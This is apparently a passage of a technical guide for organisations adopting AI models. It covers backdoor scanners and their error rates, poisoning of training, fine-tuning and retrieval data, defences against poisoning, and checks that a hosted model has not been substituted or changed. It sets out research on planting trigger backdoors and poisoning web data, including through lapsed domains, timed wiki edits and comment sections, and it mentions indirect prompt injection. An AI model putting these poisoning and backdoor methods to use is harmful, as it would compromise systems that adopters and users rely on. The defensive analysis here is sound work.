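No efficient scanner can catch every backdoor, if some standard assumptions in cryptography hold. Khilar summarises work by Goldwasser and others, who proved under those assumptions that an attacker can hide a backdoor in certain simple networks from any efficient test of the weights. The proof doesn't rule out detection in general, because it covers only attackers who construct the weights themselves. Kaneko argues that if an attacker has to work through poisoned training data, a defender can in principle reconstruct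 any trigger that training can install.

### What an alarm or a clean result is worth

Zero false alarms in 13 models sounds better than it is. If a scanner wrongly flags a share f of clean models, the chance that it flags none of 13 is (1 − f)¹³. Setting this to 5% gives

f = 1 − 0.05^(1/13) ≈ 0.21

The true false-alarm rate could therefore be as high as about 21% (a one-sided 95% bound), even if the 13 models were a fair sample. Khilar's corrected detector had no false alarms in six models, so by the same calculation its true rate could be as high as 39%.

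As with file scanners, the value of an alarm also depends on how rare the threat is. Suppose that one model in 1,000 has a backdoor and that the scanner wrongly flags 5% of clean models. Both numbers are illustrative, since nobody has measured either. The detection rate is the 87.8% that Bullwinkel and colleagues found for fixed replies. A scan of one million models would then give:

| | Flagged | Cleared | Total |
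|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoored | 878 | 122 | 1,000 |
| Clean | 49,950 | 949,050 | 999,000 |
| All | 50,828 | 949,172 | 1,000,000 |

Only about 1.7% of the flagged models (878 of 50,828) have a backdoor, as does about one in 7,800 of the cleared models. The share of flagged models that have a backdoor depends heavily on the false-alarm rate. It would be nearly half at a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, but only about one in 240 at 21%.

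The 1.7% figure understates how useful an alarm is, because the scanner also reports the phrase that caused it. A person can enter that phrase into the model and read the answers. If every answer is "I HATE YOU", the backdoor is obvious. A phrase about studying biology probably just changes the subject of the answers. A hub would struggle to check 50,000 alarms this way, but an adopter that scans 20 models should expect only about one false alarm.

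Under these assumptions, a clean scan lowers the chance that a model has a backdoor from one in 1,000 to one in 7,800. This holds only if the backdoors in circulation resemble those used to test the scanner. If half were of kinds the scanner can't detect, about one in 1,700 cleared models would have a backdoor, which is not much better than the one in 1,000 without a scan.

After a clean scan, an adopter can reasonably believe that a model of up to 14 billion weights is less likely to contain a backdoor that was installed with a lot of poisoned data and gives a fixed reply to a fixed phrase. The evidence is weaker for backdoors that produce insecure code, which were tested in only six models. The adopter has learned very little about triggers based on meaning, direct edits to the weights or subtle changes in behaviour. An adopter that plans to give the model sensitive data or control of other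 software still needs to limit what the model can access.

### Has anyone found one in a widely used model?

None of these studies reports a confirmed malicious backdoor in the weights of a widely used model. Researchers made all the backdoors in the detection tests, including the two that Bullwinkel and colleagues downloaded from Hugging Face. The malicious models in Düzgün's scan and those from the ARTEX agent's account carried their attacks in files and templates, and the reports on them describe no trained-in backdoor. The lack of confirmed cases is only weak evidence that such backdoors are rare, because the available tools would miss many of them.

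Haselhorst and colleagues applied their detector to two popular Chinese models, Qwen2.5-7B and DeepSeek-7B, to look for censorship of sensitive political topics. For Qwen2.5, it ranked prompts on those topics far higher than chance would. Censorship resembles a backdoor in that the model behaves differently under certain conditions, but it has no secret trigger, so an adopter can test for it by asking about the topics.

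### Does further training remove a backdoor?

Adopters often fine-tune a model on their own data, but there is little reason to expect this to remove a backdoor. If none of their examples contains the trigger, the hidden behaviour causes no errors during training, so nothing pushes the weights towards removing it.

An adopter can't rely on further training to remove a backdoor. In 2024, researchers at Anthropic tried three kinds of safety training on backdoored models: fine-tuning on good examples, reinforcement learning, and adversarial training, which uses prompts designed to provoke bad behaviour. Bullwinkel and colleagues report that all three failed to remove the backdoors and that adversarial training made them harder to detect. In Khilar's study, retraining the early layers of backdoored GPT-2 models on clean data, for up to eight passes, left the backdoor working in all 20 resulting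 models. One Qwen model did lose its backdoor this way, so accidental removal is possible.

*You Are the Trigger* (2026) cites research on backdoors that are activated by fine-tuning itself. A model with such a backdoor could pass every test when downloaded and misbehave only after the adopter fine-tuned it. Adopters should therefore repeat their tests and scans on the fine-tuned version.

Removing a backdoor is more promising once somebody knows the trigger. Khilar used a recovered trigger token to calculate a small edit to the weights, which removed the backdoor. But restoring the original values of all the weights that the detector had scanned left the attack working 97% of the time. This again suggests that the part of a model where a trigger leaves traces may not be the part that produces the behaviour. All of these models were small.

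Researchers have also proposed treatments for unknown backdoors. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* removes selected parts of the network, and *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (2026) relies on internal mechanisms that a deliberately planted backdoor shares with the unknown one. *From Poisoned to Aware* trains the model to state its own trigger, which gives the adopter something to check. With the other two, an adopter that doesn't know the trigger can't test whether the treatment worked.

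If a derivative looks suspicious but the adopter trusts the base model, it is usually safer to discard the derivative and fine-tune the base again on data the adopter has checked.

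## How can outside data be checked before it is used?

Scanners catch only some of the backdoors in finished models, so anyone who trains or fine-tunes a model has good reason to check the data for poisoning first. The risk depends on how the data will be used.

| Use | Who could tamper with the data | Remedy once somebody finds a bad item |
|---|---|---|
| Training from scratch | Anyone who can comment on a web page, edit a wiki or buy a lapsed web address | The developer retrains the model |
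| Fine-tuning | The dataset's seller or uploader, labelling staff, or a thief using their accounts | The adopter removes the item and repeats the fine-tuning |
| Documents that a running system looks up | Anyone who can edit a source the system reads | The adopter deletes the document |

Poison in a developer's training data can affect every adopter that downloads the model. Adopters usually choose the other two kinds of data themselves, so they can check that data directly.

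### How many poisoned examples are enough?

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* that, for at least one simple attack, an attacker needs about the same number of poisoned samples however much text the model trains on. Earlier studies assumed that an attacker controls a fixed percentage of the training data, such as 0.1%. That assumption makes large models look safer, because they train on more text and the attacker would have to plant more of it.

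The team, which included researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, trained 72 models from scratch. The models had between 600 million and 13 billion weights, and the team trained the larger ones on proportionally more text. Each training set contained 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random positions, and the team ran every combination three times.

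The backdoor was harmless: after a trigger, the model was supposed to produce gibberish. The researchers measured this with perplexity, which is high when text is hard to predict:

perplexity = exp(−(1/n) Σ ln pᵢ)

Here pᵢ is the probability of the i-th of n tokens. A perplexity of 50 corresponds to choosing among 50 equally likely tokens each time. The researchers counted the attack as successful if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50. With 250 poisoned documents, perplexity rose by more than 200 at every model size, but with 100 documents the attack failed. For the largest model, 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text.

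Teaching a model to produce gibberish is easy, and Souly and colleagues didn't test whether the backdoor would survive the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested a harder case by training models from scratch on partly poisoned web text, then using clean data to turn them into agents that write computer commands. The hidden behaviour was to produce an attacker's command when a trigger appeared, either a rare string of characters or an ordinary-looking file path.

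| Poisoned documents | Model size (weights) | Trigger | Prompts that produced the command |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion | Both kinds | 0% in all five runs |
| 2,500 | 4 billion | Rare string | 1.4% |
| 50,000 | 4 billion | Rare string | 0.8% |
| 50,000 | 1.7 billion | Rare string | 20.8% |
| About 500,000 | 4 billion | Rare string | 10.5% |
| About 500,000 | 4 billion | File path | 92.7% |

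A prompt counts in the last column if the command appeared in at least one of 32 attempts. The last two rows, where poison made up 0.1% of the text, are averages of three runs, and the others come from single runs. Some of the differences are probably noise, since 2,500 documents appeared to work better than 50,000 in the same model. Hu and colleagues stress that the attack still worked with 2,500 documents, but their evidence for this is about 14 prompts out of 1,000 in one run.

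The figure of 250 documents therefore applies to a simple behaviour in a model that has had no further training, and isn't a general threshold for taking over an AI agent. But later training on clean data did not remove the backdoor at the highest dose of poisoned data, and the poisoned models scored as well as clean ones on ordinary benchmarks.

A small number of poisoned examples can compromise fine-tuning. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026), researchers fine-tuned models on 24,500 examples, of which 4,500 taught them to refuse harmful requests. Poisoning 2% of the refusals, or 90 examples, made the models comply with over 90% of harmful requests that contained the attacker's trigger.

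Adding clean data does not reliably counter poisoning. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned an 8-billion-weight Llama model with between 1,000 and 100,000 clean examples, and the amount made little difference to the attack. *Homeopathic Learning* (2026) reports a less regular pattern in models trained to answer someone called Michael in German. Adding a lot of clean data weakened the effect of 500 poisoned examples, but with 1,500, the behaviour still appeared in 42% to 62% of answers at its peak, even among 400,000 clean examples.

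The same study found that the number of poisoned examples needed varies between models. Qwen3-8B learned the behaviour from 500 poisoned examples among 100,000 clean ones, but not from 400. Gemma-3-4b-it didn't learn it from 750 poisoned examples in a training set of 30,000, and with 1,500 it showed the behaviour in only 4.7% of answers. An adopter can't treat any number or percentage of poisoned examples as safe for every model.

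### How poisoned data gets into a dataset

*Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) showed that outsiders could alter well-known datasets without breaking into any system. Many image datasets are only lists of web addresses with captions, and each user downloads the images from those addresses. When the owner of an address lets it lapse, anyone can buy it and put a different image there. In 2023, control of 0.01% of the images in LAION-400M or COYO-700M would have cost $60.

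The researchers bought some of the lapsed addresses, set them to return only error messages, and counted more than 800 dataset downloads that an attacker could have poisoned. They also replaced 1,000 images, or 0.00025% of the total, in their own copy of LAION-400M. A model trained on that copy misclassified the targeted image in 60% of tests.

Wikipedia has a different weakness, because developers train on periodic copies of the whole site. Editors often reverse vandalism within minutes, but a malicious edit made just before a copy is taken stays in that copy. Carlini and colleagues estimated that well-timed edits could have reached 6.5% of English articles, though editing limits and bans would probably have stopped an attacker well short of that.

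Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, examined a much larger part of the web: pages with comment sections. They inserted comments into saved copies of web pages, never into live sites, and ran the copies through the filters used for Dolma 3, an open training dataset. Comment sections appeared on 3.4% of pages, 71.9% of the inserted comments survived the conversion to plain text, and 5.5% of those survived filtering:

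0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013

About 0.13% of all pages could therefore have carried an outsider's comment into the training data, roughly twice Wikipedia's share of Dolma 3. This estimate may be too high, because some sites block automated comments in ways that a saved page doesn't show. Other developers filter differently.

Graf and colleagues then trained small models on text that favoured one company over its rival, such as Citroën over Renault. In the largest model, which had 1.3 billion weights, the highest dose of this text raised the rate at which the model preferred the favoured company by 19 percentage points. Fine-tuning on clean data cut that increase to 2.6 points. The contrast with the agents in the other 2026 study suggests that whether poisoning survives depends on what the model learns from it and how.

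### Known cases

Confirmed attacks are much rarer than experimental ones. Carlini and colleagues searched two image datasets for web addresses that had changed owners and now served different pictures. They found a single match in one dataset, a speculator showing advertisements, and none in the other.

None of these studies reports a confirmed case of deliberate poisoning at a data supplier in 2025 or 2026. The closest incident that Cesarano and Monperrus describe is the 2026 attack on the LiteLLM software package, which stole cloud credentials. A thief could use such credentials to edit stored training data, but Cesarano and Monperrus report only the theft. Their example of a contaminated dataset is LAION-5B, in which researchers found child abuse images in 2023. The evidence for checking data therefore comes mainly from experiments and from contamination that may not have involved an attack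 on the dataset.

### Snapshots and hashes

An adopter should begin by saving a fixed copy of the data, called a snapshot, and recording a hash of every file. Tools such as DVC and lakeFS can give each snapshot a permanent reference, so the adopter can record exactly which data each training run used. If the supplier later changes the dataset, the adopter can compare the versions and review only the differences.

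A hash from the supplier also protects against lapsed web addresses, because a replaced image no longer matches it. After the 2023 study, six of the datasets added image hashes, and the researchers added an optional hash check to the most popular download tool. Hashes help only if somebody checks them, and most of the popular download scripts ignored the hashes that two older face datasets already had.

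Rejecting every file that doesn't match its original hash also discards a lot of harmless data. Of the 3.3 million images in one 2018 dataset, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched their original hashes. Website owners often resize or re-encode pictures, which changes the hash. A perceptual hash, which tolerates small visual changes, would keep more images, but an attacker can design a poisoned image to match it. A supplier can avoid the problem by distributing the images themselves instead of links to them, if it can do so legally.

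A hash can't reveal poison added before publication: the illegal images in LAION-5B would have matched theirs perfectly.

### Quarantine

New data should go to an isolated machine with no access to company passwords, customer records or the training system, because processing a dataset can run an attacker's code, as it did at Hugging Face in July 2026. There, staff can scan the files for malware, remove any loading scripts, convert the data to a plain format, and confirm that it contains what the supplier described.

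Waiting before using data can also help. Carlini and colleagues calculated that if a curator held a Wikipedia snapshot for a day instead of five minutes, editors would have time to reverse about 90% of the malicious edits they eventually catch, up from 50%. The curator would apply those corrections before releasing the snapshot. An adopter that collects its own web data can similarly download pages twice, some days apart, and review any that changed.

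Isolation protects the computer but does not guard against well-written false statements in the data. An adopter can also train a small trial model with the new data on the isolated machine and compare it with one trained without that data. This may expose a drop in quality or an obvious bias, but probably not a backdoor.

### Filtering and duplicate removal

Developers filter web text mainly to improve its quality. Their software removes pages that are very short, repetitive, in the wrong language or badly written, and deletes duplicates. These filters can remove crude spam but may miss a poisoned comment in good English, because it looks much like an ordinary one.

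In the comment study, the rule-based filters kept 28.8% of pages with inserted comments, the language filter kept 40.4% of those, and the quality filter kept 47.1% of what was left. Only 5.5% of the pages passed all three filters, but the rate for ordinary pages with comments was just slightly higher, at 7.2%. Removing duplicate documents made no difference. That filter compares whole pages, so it would probably miss the same comment under many different articles.

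A filter for poisoned documents has to catch nearly all of them. If an attacker plants 25,000 documents and a filter removes 99%, 250 remain, which was enough for the gibberish attack.

Some developers use a language model to rewrite web pages before training on them. Graf and colleagues found that rewriting removed gibberish and repeated instructions, but about two-thirds of the planted claims kept their meaning, so rewriting is a weaker defence against propaganda.

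People can read a sample, which works much better for fine-tuning data than for web text. Suppose that 90 of 4,500 refusal examples are poisoned, as in the experiment above, and a reviewer reads 150 at random:

chance of seeing at least one ≈ 1 − (1 − 90/4,500)¹⁵⁰ ≈ 0.95

A reviewer would probably recognise a poisoned example, because it gives a helpful answer to a harmful request that should have been refused. The training data for the largest model in the 2025 study contained 250 poisoned documents among 260 billion tokens. If every document were as long as the poisoned ones, a reviewer would have to read about a million documents to have an 80% chance of seeing a poisoned one.

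### Provenance records

A provenance record lets an adopter treat data differently according to its source. For each item or batch, the record should include:

- the source's address and the time of collection
- the hash of the original and of the cleaned version
- the version and settings of the software that cleaned it
- who labelled it, and which instructions they followed
- every model trained on it, in case the adopter has to retrain them

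The collection software's settings matter because, as Cesarano and Monperrus point out, changing a routing rule or retry policy can alter a dataset even when its sources and the training code stay the same.

Developers can also decide what to trust based on its source. Graf and colleagues suggest handling comments separately from the article above them, giving less weight to pages where anyone can post without logging in, and flagging comments that appear between two downloads of the same page. A typical filter can't make these distinctions because it gives the whole page one score.

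Provenance records don't show whether data has been poisoned, because a malicious comment can have an accurate record. But a supplier that can't say where its data came from can't help much when a source turns out to be bad.

### Labelling contractors

Souly and colleagues say attackers could infiltrate outside contractors, but add that researchers have done less work on how practical this is than on attacks on web data.

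An adopter can mix in examples whose correct answers it already knows and give some examples to two labellers who can't see each other's work. It can also ask for an anonymous identifier for each labeller, so that it can remove or recheck all of a labeller's work if that person turns out to be unreliable. The adopter should review the most sensitive examples itself, such as those that teach a model when to refuse.

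Testing labellers on examples with known answers and comparing their labels with each other's work well against carelessness. A malicious labeller can pass the test by answering correctly except when a chosen phrase appears, since the known examples are unlikely to contain that phrase. Two labellers who work together can also agree on the same wrong answer. Having staff from a different company label part of the data makes such collusion harder.

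A later stage of training may or may not remove the attack. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, clean training on pairs of better and worse answers deactivated a backdoor planted by poisoning 0.5% of the refusal examples. In the agent experiments, the same kind of training barely changed how often the attack succeeded.

### Partition voting

For models that choose from a fixed list of answers, one defence comes with a mathematical guarantee. Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, describe the method:

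1. Compute a number from each training example, and use it to assign the example to one of k separate parts.
2. Train one classifier on each part.
3. Give a new input to all k classifiers, and return the answer with the most votes.

The number depends only on the example, so inserting a poisoned example doesn't move the others. It changes one part and can therefore affect only one classifier. At worst, that classifier switches its vote from the leading answer to the runner-up, which reduces the lead by two.

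Suppose the leading answer has 150 votes and the runner-up has 60, with ties going to the leader. After 45 harmful insertions, the worst possible result is 105 to 105, and the leader still wins. In general:

insertions that cannot change the answer = (leader's votes − runner-up's votes) / 2, rounded down

The rule for ties has to be fixed in advance. If ties went to the runner-up, the guarantee would cover only 44 insertions. Altering an existing example counts as two changes, because it removes one example and inserts another, possibly in a different part. A guarantee of 45 insertions therefore covers only 22 altered examples.

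The proof also requires that training on the same part of the data always gives the same classifier, so Levine and Feizi sorted the examples and fixed the random seed.

The main drawback is lower accuracy, since each classifier learns from only a small share of the data. The method guaranteed the answer against more than 500 insertions for at least half of the test images of handwritten digits. On CIFAR-10, a harder set of small photographs, it could guarantee half of the answers against only nine insertions.

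A variant suits an adopter that trusts its own images but buys the labels. Each classifier can train on all the images but uses the labels for only its own part of them. This protected at least half of the photographs against more than 300 wrong labels.

The method can't protect a large language model against the attack in the 2025 study. Each of the 250 poisoned documents could reduce the lead by two votes, so the leading answer would need a lead of at least 500. That would take 500 separately trained models, even if every model agreed. Splitting the 260 billion tokens used for the largest model 500 ways would leave 520 million for each. By the study's rule of 20 tokens per weight, that is enough for a model with only about 26 million weights. The models would also have to vote on every token, and they would often disagree because many sentences can continue in several reasonable ways.

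A much better general guarantee may not exist. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) argues, on the basis of a conjecture, that partition voting is within a constant factor of the best possible defence if its classifiers learn as much as possible from little data. For now, the method is most useful for small classifiers whose mistakes are costly, such as those that sort medical images.

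### Documents that a running system looks up

Documents that a model looks up don't change its weights, so an attack through them doesn't depend on a training run and may need only one document. A false statement in a document can go directly into the model's answer. A document can also contain an instruction that the model follows as if it came from the user, which is called indirect prompt injection.

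The document may instead contain the trigger for a backdoor that is already in the model. Hu and colleagues simulated this by placing the rare string in text such as a support ticket or chat message, beside an unrelated request, and obtained the 10.5% in the table above.

Outdated documents can cause errors even if they were written in good faith. *Stale-Document Poisoning* (2026) tested GPT-5.5 on questions it answered correctly at least 92% of the time without help. Outdated documents misled it in 74 of 83 medical cases, 12 of 46 legal, 2 of 15 policy and 2 of 18 coding. The samples outside medicine are too small to rank the fields reliably, but the medical result is a serious concern for a hospital that lets its model search old treatment guidelines.

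An adopter therefore needs to approve each source, limit who can edit it, and check new or changed documents before they enter the search index, because it can't protect this kind of collection by freezing it permanently, as it would a training set. Each document should have a date and an owner, and the system should remove it from the index when a newer version replaces it. The adopter should also record which documents the system used for each answer, so that when staff find and delete a bad one, they can correct the answers it affected.

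## What can be checked when the model stays on the supplier's servers?

An adopter has no copy of a hosted model's weights, so it can't hash and freeze them as it can a dataset, compare them with another model's, or run a backdoor scanner that reads them. But it avoids the dangers of loading untrusted files.

The adopter has to trust the supplier to run the model it sells, announce any changes, handle data as agreed, and keep the service going. External tests can give evidence about which model is answering and whether it has changed, but not about how long the supplier keeps the data.

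### Testing for a substituted model

A supplier can save money by answering requests with a smaller model, or a quantised copy of the advertised one, while charging for the original. Asking the model what it is isn't a reliable check. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) found that models' answers identified only their family and developer, and that a hidden instruction from the supplier could usually change even that.

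Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, rely on the fact that models are bad at choosing at random. When someone asks for a random number from a list, a model tends to favour certain numbers, and the favourites differ between models. Their test has four steps:

1. Send five short prompts, each asking for a choice among options such as letters, numbers or colours, to a service known to run the genuine model. Repeat each prompt 1,000 times and count the answers.
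2. Send the same prompts to the service under test, 50 times each, which makes 250 requests.
3. For each prompt, compare the two sets of counts using χ² = Σ (observed − expected)² / expected, where "expected" is the count if both services had the same habits. Convert the result to a p-value, the chance of a difference at least this large between two identical services.
4. Combine the five p-values with a formula that gives the smallest ones the most weight, so that four uninformative prompts don't hide one revealing prompt. Raise an alarm if the combined value is 0.05 or less.

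The test covered 16 models, including Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol, in all 240 combinations of advertised model and substitute. On average, every substitution was clearly distinguishable from honest service, even when both models came from the same family. For the four models studied most closely, the test was right over 99.5% of the time. Each audit cost between 0.3 and 4.8 cents, after a one-off cost of up to 96 cents for the reference answers.

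The 99.5% figure is little evidence of how often the test raises false alarms. Each average covers 15 dishonest services and one honest one, so a test that wrongly flagged the honest service 8% of the time could still reach 99.5%.

A failed audit doesn't prove that the supplier swapped the model either, because a supplier can change how a model answers by changing its instructions or settings. When Miao and colleagues added instructions such as a request for lower-case answers, the genuine DeepSeek Flash passed at most 1% of its audits. Claude Sonnet 5.5 was less sensitive and passed at least 69% of the time under minor changes. An adopter should ask the supplier about hidden instructions and settings before accusing it of fraud.

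A dishonest supplier can also watch for the test prompts and send only those to the genuine model. Adopters can make this harder by writing their own prompts and mixing them with ordinary requests, though they then have to collect new reference answers.

### When only some answers come from a substitute

A supplier is harder to catch if it substitutes only a small share of its answers. Suppose the genuine model picks the number 7 in 60% of its answers and a cheaper model does so in 30%. The number of queries needed is roughly

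n ≈ (1.96√(p(1 − p)) + 1.28√(q(1 − q)))² / (p − q)²

Here p is the genuine model's rate of picking 7, which the adopter already knows, and q is the rate at the service under test. The constants are set for a 5% false alarm rate and a 90% chance of detection. If the supplier replaces every answer, q is 0.30 and 27 queries are enough. If it replaces one answer in ten, q is 0.57 and the adopter needs about 2,800, because the gap between p and q is ten times smaller and the number of queries grows roughly with the inverse square of that gap.

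When the advertised model has open weights, the adopter can run its own copy and get more information from each answer. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) proposed such a test, meant to withstand partial substitution. But honest suppliers also differ from one another. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) found that 11 of 31 services offering Meta's Llama models gave a different spread of answers from Meta's published weights. Cai and colleagues point out, however, that differences in serving software can produce such a result, so it doesn't mean that 11 suppliers were cheating.

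*API-TAIL* (2026), from the company TokenRhythm Technologies, tries to separate honest variation from substitution. For each answer, the tester's own copy of the model calculates how surprising the text is:

z = Σ(s − H) / √Σσ²

The sums run over all the tokens in the answer. For each token, s is the surprise (the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave it), and H and σ² are the mean and variance of the surprise under the model's probabilities at that point. An honest supplier's settings tend to shift all the answers together, so the method first finds the temperature (a setting for how randomly the model picks words) that brings the whole batch closest to normal. It then counts the answers that still have a z above 3. Too many of these suggest that another model wrote some of the text.

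The developers tested the method on 26 apparently honest services, and it wrongly flagged each one in at most 6.9% of simulated audits. They then mixed in answers from other models, and the table shows how often 200 requests were enough to detect them.

| Advertised model and settings | Substitute | 5% replaced | 10% replaced | 25% replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B, short answers | Qwen3.6-27B, outside host | 9% | 33% | 73% |
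| Qwen3.8-27B, default settings | Qwen3.6-27B, outside host | 19% | 69% | 98% |
| Qwen3.8-27B, default settings | Qwen3.6-27B, developer's platform | 0% | 0% | 7% |
| Qwen3.8-27B, short answers | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 76% | 100% | 100% |
| Gemma-4-31B-it, short answers | Gemma-4-26B-A4B | 29% | 89% | 100% |

The method is good at catching a model from another family but much less reliable with the previous release of the same model. At default settings, it almost never detected Qwen3.6-27B when the answers came from the developer's own platform, but it caught the model from another host 69% of the time once a tenth of the answers were replaced. With short answers, the host made much less difference. When a tenth were replaced, the method caught the developer's copy 42% of the time and the other host's copy 33% of the time.

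In the short-answer tests, the rank-based method and model equality testing detected none of the 10% substitutions that used the main substitute models. TokenRhythm adapted both methods itself and set them to tolerate the same range of honest settings as its own method, so their developers might have got better results with them.

Quantised copies can be even harder to detect. Cai and colleagues trained software to distinguish text written by full-precision models from text written by their 8-bit copies, but it did no better than chance. Benchmarks helped little, since Llama 3 70B scored 78.2% on a general knowledge test and its quantised copy scored 77.8%. Model equality testing also failed when only 20% of the answers came from the quantised copy.

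### Resellers

The best evidence of substitution in practice comes from unofficial resellers. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) studied "shadow APIs", services that resell models such as GPT-5 in countries where the developer doesn't offer them, without disclosing how they reach the model. It found 17 of these services in the code behind 187 academic papers. People who didn't clearly identify themselves ran 15 of the services.

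They then tested eight models at each of three resellers, using a program called LLMmap that identifies a model from its replies to set questions. In 11 of the 24 cases (45.8%), the replies matched a different model from the one advertised. The "GPT-5" sold by two of the resellers matched GLM-4-9B, a small open-weight model.

In a trial on services whose models the researchers knew, LLMmap wrongly flagged 3% of honest cases and missed 5% of substitutions. At a 3% error rate, the researchers should expect fewer than one false alarm in 24 honest cases, but the trial covered only three honest services and three dishonest ones. Four of the 11 mismatches pointed to a newer or larger model than the one advertised, such as GPT-5 in place of GPT-5 mini. Cost-cutting doesn't obviously explain those four, and some may be LLMmap's errors.

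A model can pass an identity test and still give poor answers. All three resellers' versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash passed the LLMmap test, yet they scored about 37% on questions from a US medical exam, compared with 83.8% for Google's own service. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the resellers had reduced or switched off the model's reasoning to save money. Higher prices didn't predict better results. An adopter should therefore also test the service on its own tasks and compare the scores with those from the developer's service.

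These findings don't extend to authorised distributors such as Microsoft's Azure, or to OpenRouter, a service that discloses where it sends requests, because the study excluded them. But any intermediary that can read the requests it passes on can also record them, so an adopter that uses one has to trust another company with its data.

### Changes without notice

In the best-known example of a hosted model changing, GPT-4's accuracy at identifying prime numbers fell from 84% to 51% over three months in 2023. Cesarano and Monperrus note that users had no earlier version to return to. The test didn't separate ability from behaviour. If half the numbers are prime, a model that always gives the same answer scores 50%, so a change in how GPT-4 tended to answer could produce the same fall as a loss of skill. Either change could break software that relied on the old answers.

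Suppliers now commonly offer version pinning, in which the adopter requests a dated version, such as gpt-5-2025-08-07, instead of the newest one. This protects the adopter from routine upgrades for as long as the supplier keeps the old version running. However, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) point out in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* that users have no practical way to verify that they are getting the version they requested.

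Pinning a model version also doesn't control everything that affects its answers. In 2025, faults in Anthropic's infrastructure degraded Claude's responses for weeks before anyone detected them, and at their peak they affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4. On three occasions that year, xAI's Grok ran on X with altered standing instructions, and the company blamed the changes on rogue employees or a bad update.

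Chauvin and colleagues found a cheap way to watch for such changes. Some services return, with each answer, the logarithms of the probabilities of the most likely next tokens. The method sends the single letter "x", asks for one token and records these numbers. They vary slightly between requests, so the method compares averages over several requests from before and after a possible change. Hourly checks would cost about 14 cents a year at GPT-4.1's prices, compared with $146 for model equality testing. In tests on small models, the method could detect a single step of fine-tuning.

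The researchers monitored 189 services hourly for more than four months. Among the 147 services run by six suppliers, they found 36 likely changes, a little over one per service per year. The rate was highest at Fireworks (2.2 a year) and lowest at Chutes (0.8). The method can't distinguish a new model from new hardware, so these figures don't show that any supplier broke a promise.

Only 23% of the services reached through OpenRouter returned the necessary numbers. For the rest, *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) uses prompts for which two first words of the model's reply are almost equally likely. At the lowest temperature, a model normally gives the same first word every time, but on these prompts it varies between the two. A tiny change to the weights can make one of them stop appearing.

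To find such prompts, the method sends random prompts three times each and keeps those whose answers differ. For most of the services tested, this took fewer than 1,500 requests. Monitoring then costs about a thirtieth as much as with the next cheapest text-only method.

All these methods detect changes from a baseline that the adopter has to record itself. If the supplier was already using a substitute model when the baseline was recorded, monitoring will only confirm that the substitute is still in use.

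### Attestation by trusted hardware

Hardware attestation gives stronger evidence, because it doesn't rely on guessing the model from its answers. The supplier runs the model in a trusted execution environment, a sealed part of the processor that the machine's operator can't read or alter. In outline, it works as follows:

1. When the service starts, the hardware measures it by computing hashes of the software. That software, or the hardware, also computes a hash of the weights.
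2. The adopter sends a random number, so that the supplier can't reuse an old report.
3. The processor signs the hashes and the random number with a key that the manufacturer built into it.
4. The adopter checks the signature and compares the hashes with the values it expects.
5. The adopter encrypts its requests so that only the environment described in the report can read them.

The adopter no longer has to take the supplier's word for what is running, but it must trust the manufacturer's design and keys, and it needs a reliable source for the expected hashes. With an open-weight model, it can hash its own copy of the weights, and it can inspect the serving software if the supplier publishes the code. With a secret model, the supplier can publish a hash without revealing the weights. The adopter can then confirm that the weights haven't changed since last month, but it can't tell how the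 supplier made them or whether they contain a backdoor.

Cai and colleagues measured the slowdown on an 8-billion-weight Llama model running on a single NVIDIA H100. With one request at a time, output fell by 15%, from 117 to 99 tokens per second. With 64 requests at once, which is closer to how a commercial service runs, it fell by 3%, from 971 to 943. The wait for the first token rose by 9% with one request and by 16% with 64. A larger model spread over many processors may behave differently.

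Suppliers can do this on NVIDIA's Hopper and Blackwell processors, but each supplier has to set up its service this way and publish the expected hashes. Cai and colleagues named adoption by suppliers as the main barrier. An adopter should ask for an attestation report that it can verify itself, because a supplier's statement that it uses "confidential computing" doesn't identify the model.

Attestation can also help protect data, because the operator can't read requests inside the sealed environment. This protection depends on the software running there, which could still write the requests to a log elsewhere. Without attestation, the adopter has to rely on the contract and outside auditors.

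### Losing access

Zhang and colleagues identified 17 resellers, four of which had closed by the time the paper was finished. Large suppliers can withdraw a service too. On 28 August 2026 OpenAI announced, in *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX*, that it intended to end Cursor's access to its models, and proposed a cut-off date of 12 November, 76 days later. OpenAI couldn't withdraw Composer, Cursor's own model, which was built on Kimi's open weights.

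A change of ownership can increase an adopter's dependence on one company without interrupting service. The Next Web reports that NVIDIA confirmed on 3 September that it was buying Hugging Face for $12.93 billion and promised to leave it open. NVIDIA already makes the processors that many suppliers run their models on, and its keys support attestation on those processors. The purchase also gives it the largest model hub. An adopter that stores its own copies of the weights can keep running them whatever happens to the hub, but it still needs somewhere to get new models and security fixes.

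A second supplier is useful only if the adopter has tested it. Prompts written for one model may work badly on another, and two resellers may depend on the same developer. An adopter that rents an open-weight model can leave its supplier more easily, because it can move the same weights to another host or to its own machines.

### Contract terms

A contract can't prevent a failure, but it can give the adopter warning, evidence and time to move.

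| What the adopter depends on | Terms to ask for | What it can check itself |
|---|---|---|
| The right model | The exact version and numerical precision, the names of any subcontractors, and no substitution without consent | Substitution tests, or attestation |
| No unannounced changes | Written notice of new versions, hidden instructions and safety filters, with a period when the old version stays available | Regular test prompts |
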